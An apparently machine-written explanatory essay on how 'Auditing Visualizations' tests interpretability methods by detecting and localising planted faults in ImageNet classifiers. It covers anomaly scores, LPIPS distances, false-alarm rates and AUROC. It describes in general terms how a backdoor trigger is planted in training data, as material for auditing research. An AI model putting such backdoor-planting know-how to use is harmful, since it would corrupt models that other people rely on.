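# Detection and localisation as tests of interpretability tools

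## Two questions about an explanation method

A neural network that classifies images contains millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how it arrives at an answer. Researchers therefore use explanation methods, which take a model and an input and return a picture, map or description of how the model processes that input. These methods can mislead, and one way to test them is to apply them to a model with a known fault. Detection and localisation are two such tests. Detection tests whether the explanations show that the model is unusual, and localisation tests whether the explanations are most unusual for the inputs on which the model behaves unusually. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, ran both tests on five methods for image classifiers. The revised version of the paper, from May 2023, reports that the methods exposed models with grossly unusual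 behaviour, struggled with subtler cases and often failed to identify the inputs responsible.

A backdoor is a planted rule that makes a model give a chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. In an image classifier, for example, the trigger could be a small yellow square in the corner and the chosen output could be "goldfish". An attacker could plant this rule by pasting the square onto a small share of the training photographs, relabelling those as goldfish and training as usual. The finished model would classify ordinary photographs of dogs, teapots and fire engines about as well as a model without the backdoor, but it would label a photograph of a dog "goldfish" if the square were in the corner.

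A buyer who runs this model on an ordinary test set finds nothing wrong, because none of the photographs contain the yellow square. Explanation methods should help here, since they use the network's activations and gradients as well as its outputs, and the rule about the square must be somewhere in the network.

The buyer might want to know whether the model is unusual at all, or which photographs in a collection make it do something odd. A method could be good for one purpose and useless for the other. If the backdoor shifted every explanation by the same small amount, with or without a square in the photograph, the buyer could tell from the explanations that the model was odd but not when it misbehaves. If the explanations stayed normal for every photograph without a square, a buyer with only clean photographs would learn nothing about the model, even though a photograph with the square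 would stand out at once.

Detection means showing that a model as a whole is unusual. Localisation means giving higher anomaly scores to the inputs on which the model behaves unusually than to other inputs. An anomaly score measures how much a model's explanation of an input differs from the explanations that normal models produce.

| | Detection | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A model | An input |
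| What the tester must already have | Normal models for comparison, a model known to be unusual, and a sample of ordinary inputs | Normal models for comparison, a model known to be unusual, and inputs sorted by whether that model treats them unusually |
| What comes out | A judgement on the whole model | A ranking of inputs from most to least suspicious |

The tester needs the sorted inputs only to check whether the ranking is correct. A buyer who already knew which photographs triggered the backdoor would have little need for the method.

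Two related tasks need separate names. Trigger highlighting means marking the part of a single input that causes the unusual behaviour, for example with a heat map that lights up on the yellow square. Identification means stating correctly what the unusual behaviour is, in this case that a yellow square makes the model label any photograph "goldfish". Many papers use "localisation" for trigger highlighting, and the full title of *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced one of the five methods, contains "Gradient-based Localization", meaning finding a region within an image. A ranking of whole photographs does not show where the square is, so a method that succeeds at localisation in the sense used here may still fail at trigger highlighting.

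### Why testers plant the fault

Suppose an unfamiliar model is given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and the heat map meant to explain its output highlights the lawn instead of the dog. The model may rely on grass to recognise dogs, or the map may be misleading, and we can't tell which from the map alone.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, ran into this problem when they looked for a way to evaluate their own method. Researchers had proposed scrambling the pixels that a method scores highest and checking how far the model's confidence falls. But the confidence might fall only because scrambled photographs look like nothing in the training data. Another proposal was to count how much of the score lands inside a hand-drawn box around the object, which penalises a method for correctly giving a high score to background that the model uses. Nearly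 every empirical test they could think of confused the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving method, so they argued from axioms instead.

Planting the fault removes one of these unknowns. The tester built the model, so they know that it is unusual, how it is unusual, and usually on which inputs. If the explanations don't reflect this, the method has failed. Denain and Steinhardt use the term "counterauditing" for this check on the methods that people use to audit models.

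A counteraudit is more informative when the method fails than when it passes. If a method misses a deliberately planted backdoor, its failure to find anything in another model is poor evidence that the other model is clean. But a method that finds every planted backdoor may still miss a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.

### Twelve normal models and twenty-four unusual ones

Denain and Steinhardt define an anomalous model as one that differs from a reference set of normal models. Their reference set contains 12 ResNet-50s, a widely used type of image network with 50 layers. All 12 were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the photographs.

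One normal model would not be enough, because two training runs from different seeds end in different weights and give different explanations of the same photograph, even though neither model has anything wrong with it. The twelve normal models give an idea of how much harmless variation to expect, and only a difference beyond that is evidence of an anomaly.

The 24 anomalous models fall into seven families, each made by one kind of change. "Anomalous" does not mean worse here, since engineers make several of these changes on purpose to improve a model. The tests measure only whether an explanation method's output reflects the changes. Denain and Steinhardt divide the families into stark anomalies, which lower accuracy on ordinary test data, and subtle ones, which show only on particular inputs.

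Ten models belong to the stark families. Three come from randomised smoothing, which trains a network on photographs with random noise added, so that small changes to an image rarely change the label. Six come from adversarial training, which slightly alters each photograph to make the current network as wrong as possible, then trains the network to classify the altered version correctly. Such a network resists deliberate tampering but is usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered photographs. The tenth model has a shape bias, meaning that it classifies objects by their outline. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, so they tend to label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant.

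The other 14 models belong to the subtle families:

- Six have backdoors. They behave normally until a trigger appears, like the classifier with the yellow square.
- Four rely on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in training but has nothing to do with the task. A small mark in the image that differs from class to class would be one. The model learns to go by the mark, and errs when the mark and the object disagree.
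- Three have a missing class. The experimenters left a class out of the training data, so the model has no way to recognise its members and puts them under some other label. One class out of a thousand makes up a tenth of a percent of a balanced test set, which is why overall accuracy hardly registers the gap (this reference's own arithmetic).
- One learned from photographs with blurred faces. Any peculiarity should appear in photographs of people, if it appears at all.

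The last of these is much milder than a backdoor. A backdoored model mislabels a photograph that contains the trigger, whereas a model trained on images in which every face was blurred may well classify a photograph of a person correctly. "Unusual behaviour" therefore covers quite different degrees of oddity, even within the subtle group.

The labels "stark" and "subtle" apply to families of models, and they don't fit every model in a family either. Among the models with a spurious cue, the one at the setting δ = 1.0 loses a lot of accuracy on ordinary photographs, although its family counts as subtle. This is unsurprising if the cue was nearly always present in training, since the network could then classify most training images without learning what the objects look like. Not every adversarially trained model loses accuracy, although that family counts as stark. A success on a "subtle"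 model may therefore be partly due to an accuracy drop that any ordinary test would have caught.

The families also vary widely in size. Adversarial training and backdoors together account for half of the 24 models, while shape bias and blurred faces have only one model each, so a method's record on either of the last two is a single observation.

Denain and Steinhardt released the weights of all 36 networks with the paper, along with the explanations, the anomaly scores and the photographs. The photographs for detection are 50 images sampled from ImageNet, while localisation uses a separate set of normal and abnormal images for each anomalous model. Detecting a backdoored model is hard with these photographs because the method has to reveal the difference on images without the trigger.

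### How the five methods work

Four of the five are attribution methods, which score each pixel by its relevance to the model's output, such as the network's score for the class "dog". The fifth, caricatures, produces a new image instead.

The attribution methods all build on the gradient. For a single pixel, this is the rate at which the dog score changes as the pixel's value rises. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward sweep, from the output through the layers to the image. The layers contain simple units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a ReLU received a negative number when the photograph went through the network, the backward sweep stops at that unit.

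Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second reason to stop and named the result Guided Backpropagation. The sweep now also discards any signal that is itself negative. For unit $i$ in layer $l$,

$$R^{l}_i = \mathbf{1}[a^{l}_i > 0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}_i > 0]\cdot R^{l+1}_i ,$$

where $a^{l}_i$ is the number that entered the ReLU on the way up, $R^{l+1}_i$ is the signal that arrives on the way down, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take three units that received 3, 2 and −1 on the way up, with signals of 0.5, −0.6 and 0.4 coming down. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 0.5, −0.6 and 0. Guided Backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0 and 0.

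Negative signals come from neurons that lower the score. Removing these signals leaves only what raises the score and makes the pictures much sharper. However, the pictures no longer show a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves point out, so they can't be used to determine how much the dog score would change if a pixel changed.

Plain gradients have a different weakness, for which Sundararajan and colleagues give a tiny example: a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. Integrated Gradients, their remedy, collects gradients all the way from a neutral baseline to the input. For photographs the baseline $x'$ can be a black image. The score of pixel $i$ is

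$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the model's output for the class in question. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the photograph fades in from black. The method computes the gradient for pixel $i$ at each stage, averages over the stages, and multiplies by the distance between the pixel's value and its baseline. In the one-input example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, which is exactly the rise in the output (this reference's own arithmetic). In practice a sum over some tens or hundreds of stages replaces the integral. Readers who compare the formula in *Auditing Visualizations* will find $x_i$ in a place where the whole image $x$ belongs, which is a slip.

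The score matches the output in that example because of a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They prove that the scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. They also require that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however different their weights, and Integrated Gradients meets this requirement. The method can therefore reveal only what affects a model's outputs on some input, which may be a faded copy of the photograph.

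Grad-CAM stops the backward sweep early, at the last convolutional layer. A layer of this type holds a stack of feature maps, small grids in which each cell records how strongly some learned pattern is present at that place in the photograph. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each map to find out how much the map matters, adds the maps up with these weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

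$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $y$ is the class score, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of cells in it and $M$ is the final heat map. In a ResNet-50 with the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid has only 7 by 7 cells, and each cell corresponds to a block 32 pixels wide. The map can therefore show that the dog's head matters, but it is too coarse to pick out the whiskers.

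Guided Grad-CAM restores detail by enlarging the heat map to the size of the photograph and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation picture. *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (2016), a short companion to the main paper, describes the result as high-resolution and class-specific. It also reports an experiment similar to a detection test, in which untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by the explanations alone, even when both networks made the same predictions. This is encouraging, but a difference in general quality is probably easier to spot than a rule that takes effect only when a yellow square appears.

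When a photograph passes through a neural network, each neuron in a layer takes on an activation, a number for how strongly it responds. A list of these numbers means little to a human reader. Feature visualisation, which *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains for a general audience, constructs an idealised image that would produce them. A Caricature does this for one photograph's activations in a chosen layer, and exaggerates them. In *Research: Caricatures*, a note on unpublished work posted openly for comment, Chris Olah (2018) describes the result as a new image with a similar but more extreme activation pattern. An optimiser adjusts the new image's pixels step by step until the layer responds as it did to the original, only more strongly. If the layer responded mainly to a dog's fur and floppy ears, the Caricature fills up with fur and floppy ears and leaves out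 anything the layer did not respond to.

Olah valued the technique for two related reasons. The picture uses the pattern across the whole layer, so it does not depend on which neurons somebody chooses to look at, and it allows comparison between models. Neuron 17 in one network may have nothing in common with neuron 17 in another trained from a different seed, so comparing pictures of the two shows very little about how the networks differ. Caricatures of the same dog from two networks can be compared, and so can heat maps of it, because they score the same pixels. Both tests depend on this comparability, since they compare a model's explanation of a photograph with the reference models' explanations of the same one.

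## Detection: does the method show that a model is unusual?

Denain and Steinhardt compute one score for each model, without anyone having to look at the pictures the explanation method produces. The score increases with the distance between the model's explanations and those of the 12 reference models. If a model scores higher than every reference model, the explanation method has detected it.

### From fifty photographs to one number

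Denain and Steinhardt drew 50 photographs at random from ImageNet's test set and explained each one with all 36 networks, so each attribution method produced 1,800 pictures. Caricatures took more work because every layer of a network has its own. For these, they picked seven layers from different parts of the network and gave the optimiser 512 steps per picture, which makes 12,600 pictures and about 6.5 million steps (this reference's own arithmetic). They mostly ran the methods with the default settings of public software libraries, and tuning those settings might give better results.

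An attribution method also needs a class to explain, and in this test it was always the class that the network predicted. If one network mistakes a husky for a wolf, its heat map shows what looks like a wolf, and the test compares it with maps that show what looks like a husky. A wrong label alone can therefore make an explanation look unusual.

Denain and Steinhardt next measure how different two pictures look, using LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance that compares the activations the pictures cause in a trained image network. This network is not one of the 36 under test. Subtracting one picture from the other pixel by pixel works badly because if a heat map moves two pixels to the left, every edge in it counts as a difference, although a person would hardly notice.

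LPIPS comes from Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They collected a large set of human judgements about which images look alike and found that activations of deep networks matched these judgements much better than any earlier measure did. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on recognising AI-generated images, contains a plain account of the calculation. Both pictures go through the network, and a program records the activations at several layers. It multiplies each channel (the responses to one learned pattern) by a learned weight, takes the squared difference between the two pictures at each position, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

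$$d(u,v)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot\big(\phi^{l}_{hw}(u)-\phi^{l}_{hw}(v)\big)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the two pictures, and $\phi^{l}_{hw}$ is the list of normalised activations at row $h$ and column $w$ of layer $l$, which has height $H_l$ and width $W_l$. The learned weights $w_l$ have one entry per channel, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel by its weight.

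LPIPS can use any of three networks: AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet. The main results of *Auditing Visualizations* use AlexNet, which Zhang and colleagues had found to work best. The ranking of the explanation methods changes somewhat with the other two networks.

LPIPS is supposed to match human perception, so a difference that people would not see should add little to the distance, even if it is perfectly regular and a statistical test would find it at once. LPIPS also averages over positions, so the rest of the picture dilutes a difference in one small corner. It is unclear how well LPIPS works for explanations, because the human judges compared ordinary images with distorted copies, and a blurry heat map is a different kind of picture.

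With a distance in hand, the anomaly score is a simple ratio. Let $z=E(f,x)$ be the explanation that method $E$ gives for model $f$ and photograph $x$, and let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the explanations of the same photograph for the $n$ reference models $g_1,\dots,g_n$. Then

$$A(f,E,x)=\frac{\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(z,z_i)}{\dfrac{2}{n(n-1)}\displaystyle\sum_{1\le i<j\le n} d(z_i,z_j)} .$$

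The numerator is the new model's average distance from the reference models. The denominator is the average distance between reference models across all distinct pairs (66 pairs for 12 models).

Suppose there are only three references, and the distances between their explanations of a photograph are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25, an average of 0.25. The new model's explanation is 0.40, 0.35 and 0.45 from theirs, an average of 0.40. The anomaly score is 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, so the new model is 60 percent further from the references than they are from each other. A score near 1 would mean that the new model differs from the references about as much as they differ from each other.

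The division matters because normal models' heat maps vary more on some photographs than on others. Normal models may give nearly the same heat map for a plain picture of a teapot, while their maps for a crowded street scene may differ widely. An extra distance of 0.1 is therefore unusual only for the teapot. If the references lie 0.10 apart on the teapot and 0.40 apart on the street, a new model at distances of 0.20 and 0.50 scores 2.0 on the teapot and 1.25 on the street. Without the division, the street scene would dominate the average.

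A model's overall score $\bar A(f,E)$ is the average over the 50 photographs and, for Caricatures, over the seven layers as well. Averaging favours faults that affect nearly every explanation a little over faults that affect a few explanations a lot. Random photographs also contain few examples of rare behaviour.

### How often a normal model would fail

Method $E$ detects model $f$ if

$$\bar A(f,E) > \max_{i}\bar A(g_i,E),$$

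that is, if the model's overall score is higher than the highest score of any reference model. This rule has a practical advantage over a fixed cut-off such as 1.2. The scores of normal models may spread widely for one method and narrowly for another, and the rule adapts to that.

But a normal model can also exceed the highest reference score. Suppose someone trains a thirteenth network with the same recipe and a new seed. The thirteen networks are exchangeable, meaning that they differ only by chance, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. If the test treats them all alike, it flags the new network about 1 time in 13, or 7.7 percent of the time. (The calculations in the rest of this discussion of the threshold are this report's own.) With $n$ reference networks the rate is 1 in $n+1$, so a tester who wants a false-alarm rate of 1 percent needs 99 normal networks.

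The test may not treat them all alike, because the numerator of the anomaly score averages the distances to all the references. If $f$ is itself a reference, one of these distances is from its explanation to itself, which is zero.

In the example, the three references have average distances of 0.25, 0.225 and 0.275 from the other two, which give scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. Including the zero leaves each total distance unchanged but divides it by three instead of two, so the scores drop to 0.67, 0.60 and 0.73. An ordinary new model at a distance of 0.25 from each reference scores 1.0. The test passes this model if the zero is left out, because the highest reference score is then 1.1, but flags it if the zero is included, because the highest is then only 0.73.

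With 12 references the effect is smaller but doesn't vanish. Read literally, the formula gives the references an average score of exactly 11/12, or about 0.92, while a new normal model would score about 1 on average. A model with that score would fail unless the oddest reference was at least 9 percent further from the other references than average. The false-alarm rate could be close to 1 in 13 or many times higher, depending on how much the references vary.

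Denain and Steinhardt's code repository, *auditing-vis*, has one script that computes the anomaly scores for detection and another that turns them into final results, but its instructions don't mention the zero. Neither does the description of the data for *Auditing Visualizations*. The data should show whether the calculation includes the zero, since they contain an anomaly score for each method, image and model. For any photograph and any attribution method, the scores of the 12 reference models must average exactly 11/12 with the zero and exactly 1 without it.

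In the published results, none of the five methods flagged any of the three missing-class models or the blurred-face model, so all 20 verdicts were negative. If the true false-alarm rate were one half, 20 independent verdicts would all be negative about once in a million tries. At a rate of 1 in 13, it would happen about one time in five. The verdicts are far from independent, because they rest on the same photographs and references, and Guided Grad-CAM is partly made of two of the other methods. With only four independent verdicts, the chance at a rate of one half would be 1 in 16. Still, a badly lowered threshold would probably have produced at least one flag. This is indirect evidence that either Denain and Steinhardt left the zero out, or the references vary enough for it to matter little.

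Even the exact version of the argument has a small gap, because each reference is compared with 11 models and the new model with 12, and the denominator contains only references. To get a rate of exactly 1 in 13, a tester would have to pool all 13 models and score each against the other 12.

### What the five methods detected

Denain and Steinhardt report the fraction of each family that a method detected. The table below converts these fractions into numbers of models. Adversarial training has two rows because one version limits how much the training may change each pixel value in a photograph separately, while the other limits the size of the whole change.

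| Family | Models | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shape bias | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training, limit per pixel value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial training, limit on whole change | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
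| Spurious cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 24 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

In the stark families, every method detected every model, except that Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM missed the one with the weakest adversarial training. In the subtle families, the five methods together made 26 detections out of a possible 70. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 13 would account for about five of those (this reference's own calculation).

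The successes on stark models are less impressive because measuring accuracy on a test set would also show that these models are unusual. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76 percent on clean photographs, whereas the shape-biased model reaches 60.2 percent and randomised smoothing lowers accuracy to 40 percent or less.

The attribution methods may also be detecting this loss of accuracy. If accuracy falls from 76 to 40 percent, at least 36 photographs in 100 must get a different label, or around 18 in a sample of 50 (this report's arithmetic). On those photographs, the heat map for the smoothed network explains one class and the maps for most references explain another. The maps would probably differ even if the method revealed nothing about the network beyond its answer. Caricatures don't depend on a predicted class, so this doubt does not apply to them.

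Among the subtle families, the methods differed most on the backdoors. Caricatures detected all six, which is surprising because the backdoored networks lose at most one percentage point of accuracy and the random photographs do not contain the trigger. Learning the planted rule evidently changed how the networks' layers respond to ordinary photographs. Integrated Gradients detected one of the six, and even that success is doubtful, because a method that could not detect backdoors at all, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 13 per verdict, would still flag at least one of six independent models 38 percent of the time (this reference's own arithmetic).

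The ranking of the methods reverses for spurious cues. The cue is the class number, printed in the bottom right corner of a fraction δ of the training photographs, and the four models have δ at 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Integrated Gradients detected all four, even the one at δ = 0.1. Caricatures, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM detected one each. Only the fraction of models detected was published, so it is unclear which one each method detected, but the most likely is the model at δ = 1.0, which lost a lot of accuracy. The model at δ = 0.3 lost hardly any. Denain and Steinhardt compared its Guided Backpropagation and Caricatures pictures with those of a normal model by eye and found them very similar.

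No method detected the other four subtle models in the main results. For the missing classes, Denain and Steinhardt had removed all photographs of backpacks, academic gowns or Welsh springer spaniels. They included a dog breed because ImageNet has a hundred or so, and they expected one missing breed to be especially hard to notice. The network trained on images with blurred faces loses less than one percentage point of accuracy overall but does much worse on some classes, such as harmonicas, which people tend to photograph in front of a face.

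A tester could combine methods. Integrated Gradients and Caricatures together detect all ten stark models, all six backdoors and all four spurious cues, or 20 of 24 models by this reference's own count. But if an alarm from either method is enough, the false alarm rate rises to as much as 2 in 13. The pair looks best partly because it was chosen using these 24 models, and nobody knows how well it would do on others.

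### A fault or a different training recipe?

The reference models differ only in their random seed, so they share all their other training settings. Many of these settings have nothing to do with faults, such as the batch size (the number of photographs the network processes between weight updates) and the number of epochs (passes through the training data).

Denain and Steinhardt took many of their anomalous models from other research groups, which had used different training settings. The reference models were trained with a batch size of 300 and the outside models with 512 or 256, and some networks trained for 90 epochs and others for 60. When a method flags an outside model, it may be detecting these differences in training rather than the anomaly.

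This is more than a minor worry because the outside models are spread unevenly over the families. At least nine of the ten stark models came from outside (the three smoothed ones and the six adversarially trained ones), while Denain and Steinhardt trained all 14 subtle models themselves. The main finding is that methods detect stark anomalies and struggle with subtle ones, but the same results would fit if the methods were detecting outside training recipes instead.

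One of the models serves as a partial control. Salman and colleagues adversarially trained a series of ResNet-50s for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They kept the batch size at 512 and trained each model for 90 epochs, varying only the radius, which limits how far the training may alter a photograph. Denain and Steinhardt used four of these models.

| Radius | Accuracy on clean photographs (%) | Methods that detected the model |
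|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 75.80 | not among the 24 models |
| 0.01 | 75.68 | Integrated Gradients, Caricatures |
| 0.1 | 74.78 | all five |
| 1 | 70.43 | all five |
| 5 | 56.13 | all five |

A radius of 0.01 is tiny. Concentrated on one colour value of a single pixel, the whole change would move that value by less than 3 steps on a scale of 255. Spread over the photograph, it would be far too faint to see. The loss of 0.12 percentage points in accuracy is also smaller than the sampling error of a test with 50,000 photographs, which is about 0.19 points (both calculations are this reference's own). In a smaller network, the ResNet-18, the version trained at this radius scored slightly higher than the ordinary one, at 69.90 against 69.79 percent. So the model at radius 0.01 is close to a normal network, although it was trained differently.

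Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM did not flag the model that had only the change of recipe, so their detection of the models at larger radii must have to do with the adversarial training. The most informative result is at radius 0.1, where the network loses only about one percentage point of accuracy, hardly more than a backdoored one, yet every method detected it. A drop in accuracy is therefore not the only thing that makes a model easy to detect. Adversarial training changes which features a network relies on for photographs in general, so its effects are likely to appear in most of the 50 explanations.

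The control is not reassuring for Integrated Gradients and Caricatures, because both flagged the model at radius 0.01. They may be sensitive enough to detect very weak adversarial training, or they may have detected the batch size, and the table doesn't show which. This matters most for Caricatures, which have the best record of the five methods.

A better control is the ordinary ResNet-50 from the first row of the table, which Salman and colleagues also released. It was trained with the same recipe as the others, but without adversarial training. If Integrated Gradients or Caricatures also flagged this network, the recipe would be the likely cause. If they didn't, that would be some evidence that they had detected the effects of adversarial training in the model at radius 0.01.

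This series covers only one foreign recipe. The smoothed networks came from a different collection, so a method unaffected by a batch size of 512 might still be affected by something else in their training. But there is separate evidence that smoothing itself makes a difference. Denain and Steinhardt had three smoothed models trained with different amounts of noise, and the explanations looked less like those of a normal model as the noise increased. If the three models shared a recipe and only the recipe mattered, all three should look about equally odd.

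The home-made models raise a milder version of the problem. Planting a backdoor involves training the network on altered photographs with wrong labels, which may have side effects besides teaching it the rule. Caricatures detect all six backdoored networks from photographs without a trigger, but they may be detecting either the rule or a side effect of the training. One could find out by training another network on photographs that contain the same trigger just as often but have correct labels, so that the training doesn't teach it the rule. If Caricatures reflect the backdoor itself, they should not flag this network.

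### Is the test easy?

Another reason to take failures more seriously than passes, according to Denain and Steinhardt, is that their test is easy. The tester can compare the model with 12 normal networks that have the same architecture and were trained on the same data. The explanations only have to be different, and nobody has to understand them or work out what is wrong with the model. A computer compares the pictures, so it can detect small differences that a tired person might miss. A real auditor with one unfamiliar network and no references would have a much harder task.

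The auditor therefore learns little from a pass. If a network scores 1.6 and the references all stay below 1.1, the auditor knows only that something sets the network apart. It could be a backdoor, an unusual batch size or a deliberate improvement such as adversarial training.

The test is hard in other respects, which weakens the argument about failures. It uses random photographs, one distance and a plain average, and each of these can lose information that the explanations contain. If the network with blurred faces gives odd heat maps only for people playing the harmonica, the method has shown that the network is unusual, but the average over 50 random photographs hides this. If a backdoor shifts every heat map very slightly in the same direction, LPIPS may miss the shift because it was designed to match human perception, while a classifier trained on heat maps from normal and backdoored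 networks might detect it. The test therefore judges the combination of method, photographs, distance and average. This combination is a reasonable stand-in for a person looking at a handful of heat maps, so a failure suggests that such a person would also miss the fault, but it doesn't prove that the explanations contain no trace of it.

The reference models are the most questionable part of the method. They are expensive, and a buyer who can afford to train 12 clean networks has little need to buy another. The buyer will also rarely know the seller's exact training recipe. The false-alarm rate of 1 in 13 assumes that a clean model differs from the references only by its seed, so it no longer holds when the recipes differ. An honest seller who uses a larger batch size might fail every time. The buyer could avoid this by training the references with a variety of recipes, but the references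 would then differ more from each other, which would increase the denominator of the anomaly score and make subtle faults even harder to detect.

The reference networks also determine what counts as normal, including any faults they share. All 12 presumably share the usual reliance on texture, so the test treats the shape-biased network as the anomaly. If all 12 had learned the same spurious cue from ImageNet, a new network that relied on it would score about 1, and the test might flag a network that didn't.

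For this reason "anomaly" is not quite the right target, and Denain and Steinhardt would like to replace it with deviation from a specification, a statement of what the model is supposed to do. A specification could say, for example, that a small square in the corner must never change the label. A backdoored network breaks this rule whether or not other networks do, and a network trained with an unusual batch size doesn't break it just by being different. But nobody can write down what makes something look like a dog, which is why people train networks on photographs, so nobody can write a complete specification either. Partial specifications, such as the rule about the square, are feasible, but they cover only faults that somebody has thought of. Testing an explanation method this way would also require a new standard of comparison. Reference models show the tester what a normal heat map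 of a given photograph looks like, whereas the rule about the square doesn't determine what the heat map should look like for a network that follows it.

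## AUROC as a measure of localisation

The detection test produces one verdict per model. A localisation test has to judge a ranking of inputs, and the usual measure for this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each anomalous model, Denain and Steinhardt took 40 normal photographs and 40 on which the model behaves unusually, such as photographs with a backdoor trigger, and computed the anomaly scores of all 80. AUROC measures how consistently the unusual photographs score higher than the normal ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Calculations below that name no source are this reference's own.)

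### From eighty scores to one area

Cortes and Mohri's *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve* traces the curve to signal detection theory, where researchers first used it to study radio signals. To draw it, the tester starts with a threshold above all 80 scores and lowers it step by step, flagging every photograph that scores above it. At each step, the tester plots the true-positive rate (the share of unusual photographs flagged) on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate (the share of normal photographs flagged) on the horizontal axis. The curve goes up by 1/40 each time the threshold passes an unusual photograph and right by 1/40 each time it passes a normal one.

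The whole curve fits in a small table when there are three photographs of each kind. Suppose the unusual photographs score 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9, and the normal ones score 1.0, 0.95 and 0.8.

| Score the threshold has just passed | Kind of photograph | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | unusual | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1.1 | unusual | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1.0 | normal | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.95 | normal | 2/3 | 2/3 |
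| 0.9 | unusual | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | normal | 1 | 1 |

The area under this curve consists of three columns, one for each normal photograph. Each is 1/3 wide, and their heights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1, so the area is 7/9, or 0.78.

The height of each column is the share of unusual photographs that score higher than that column's normal photograph, so adding up the columns amounts to counting pairs of one unusual and one normal photograph. There are nine such pairs. The unusual photographs at 1.4 and 1.1 score higher than all three normal ones, and the one at 0.9 scores higher than only the normal one at 0.8, which gives seven pairs out of nine. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the unusual photograph scores higher, with a tie counting as half.

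In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained the area under the ROC curve to radiologists, who were using these curves to compare imaging techniques without a clear idea of what the area meant. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", and the area was 0.893. Given a random scan from a diseased patient and one from a healthy patient, the reader would therefore have rated the diseased patient's scan as more suspicious about 89 percent of the time.

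They also pointed out that statisticians already knew this quantity from the Mann–Whitney test (or Wilcoxon test), which checks whether one group tends to have higher values than another. The test statistic $U$ is the number of correct pairs. There is a quick way to compute it from ranks. With $p$ unusual and $q$ normal photographs, rank all the scores from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the unusual ones to get $R$. Then

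$$U = R - \frac{p(p+1)}{2}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \frac{U}{pq}.$$

In the example the unusual photographs have ranks 2, 5 and 6, so $R = 13$, $U = 13 - 6 = 7$, and AUROC is again 7/9.

An AUROC of 1 means that every unusual photograph scores higher than every normal one. At 0.5, a random unusual photograph is equally likely to score higher or lower than a random normal one, so the ranking is no better than chance. Below 0.5, unusual photographs tend to score lower than normal ones, and at 0 they all do. Such a ranking still contains information, since reversing one with an AUROC of 0.1 gives an AUROC of 0.9. But an auditor who doesn't already know which photographs are unusual can't tell that the ranking needs reversing.

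Because a method no better than chance gets an AUROC of 0.5, values of 0.6 or 0.7 can sound better than they are. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) mentions an equivalent index, 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect method. On that scale, an AUROC of 0.7 becomes 0.4.

### The range that chance produces

Seven correct pairs out of nine is very weak evidence that the method works, because there are only three photographs of each kind. If the scores were unrelated to the fault, all 20 ways of distributing the six ranks between the two groups would be equally likely. Four of these give seven or more correct pairs, so the method would do at least this well by chance one time in five.

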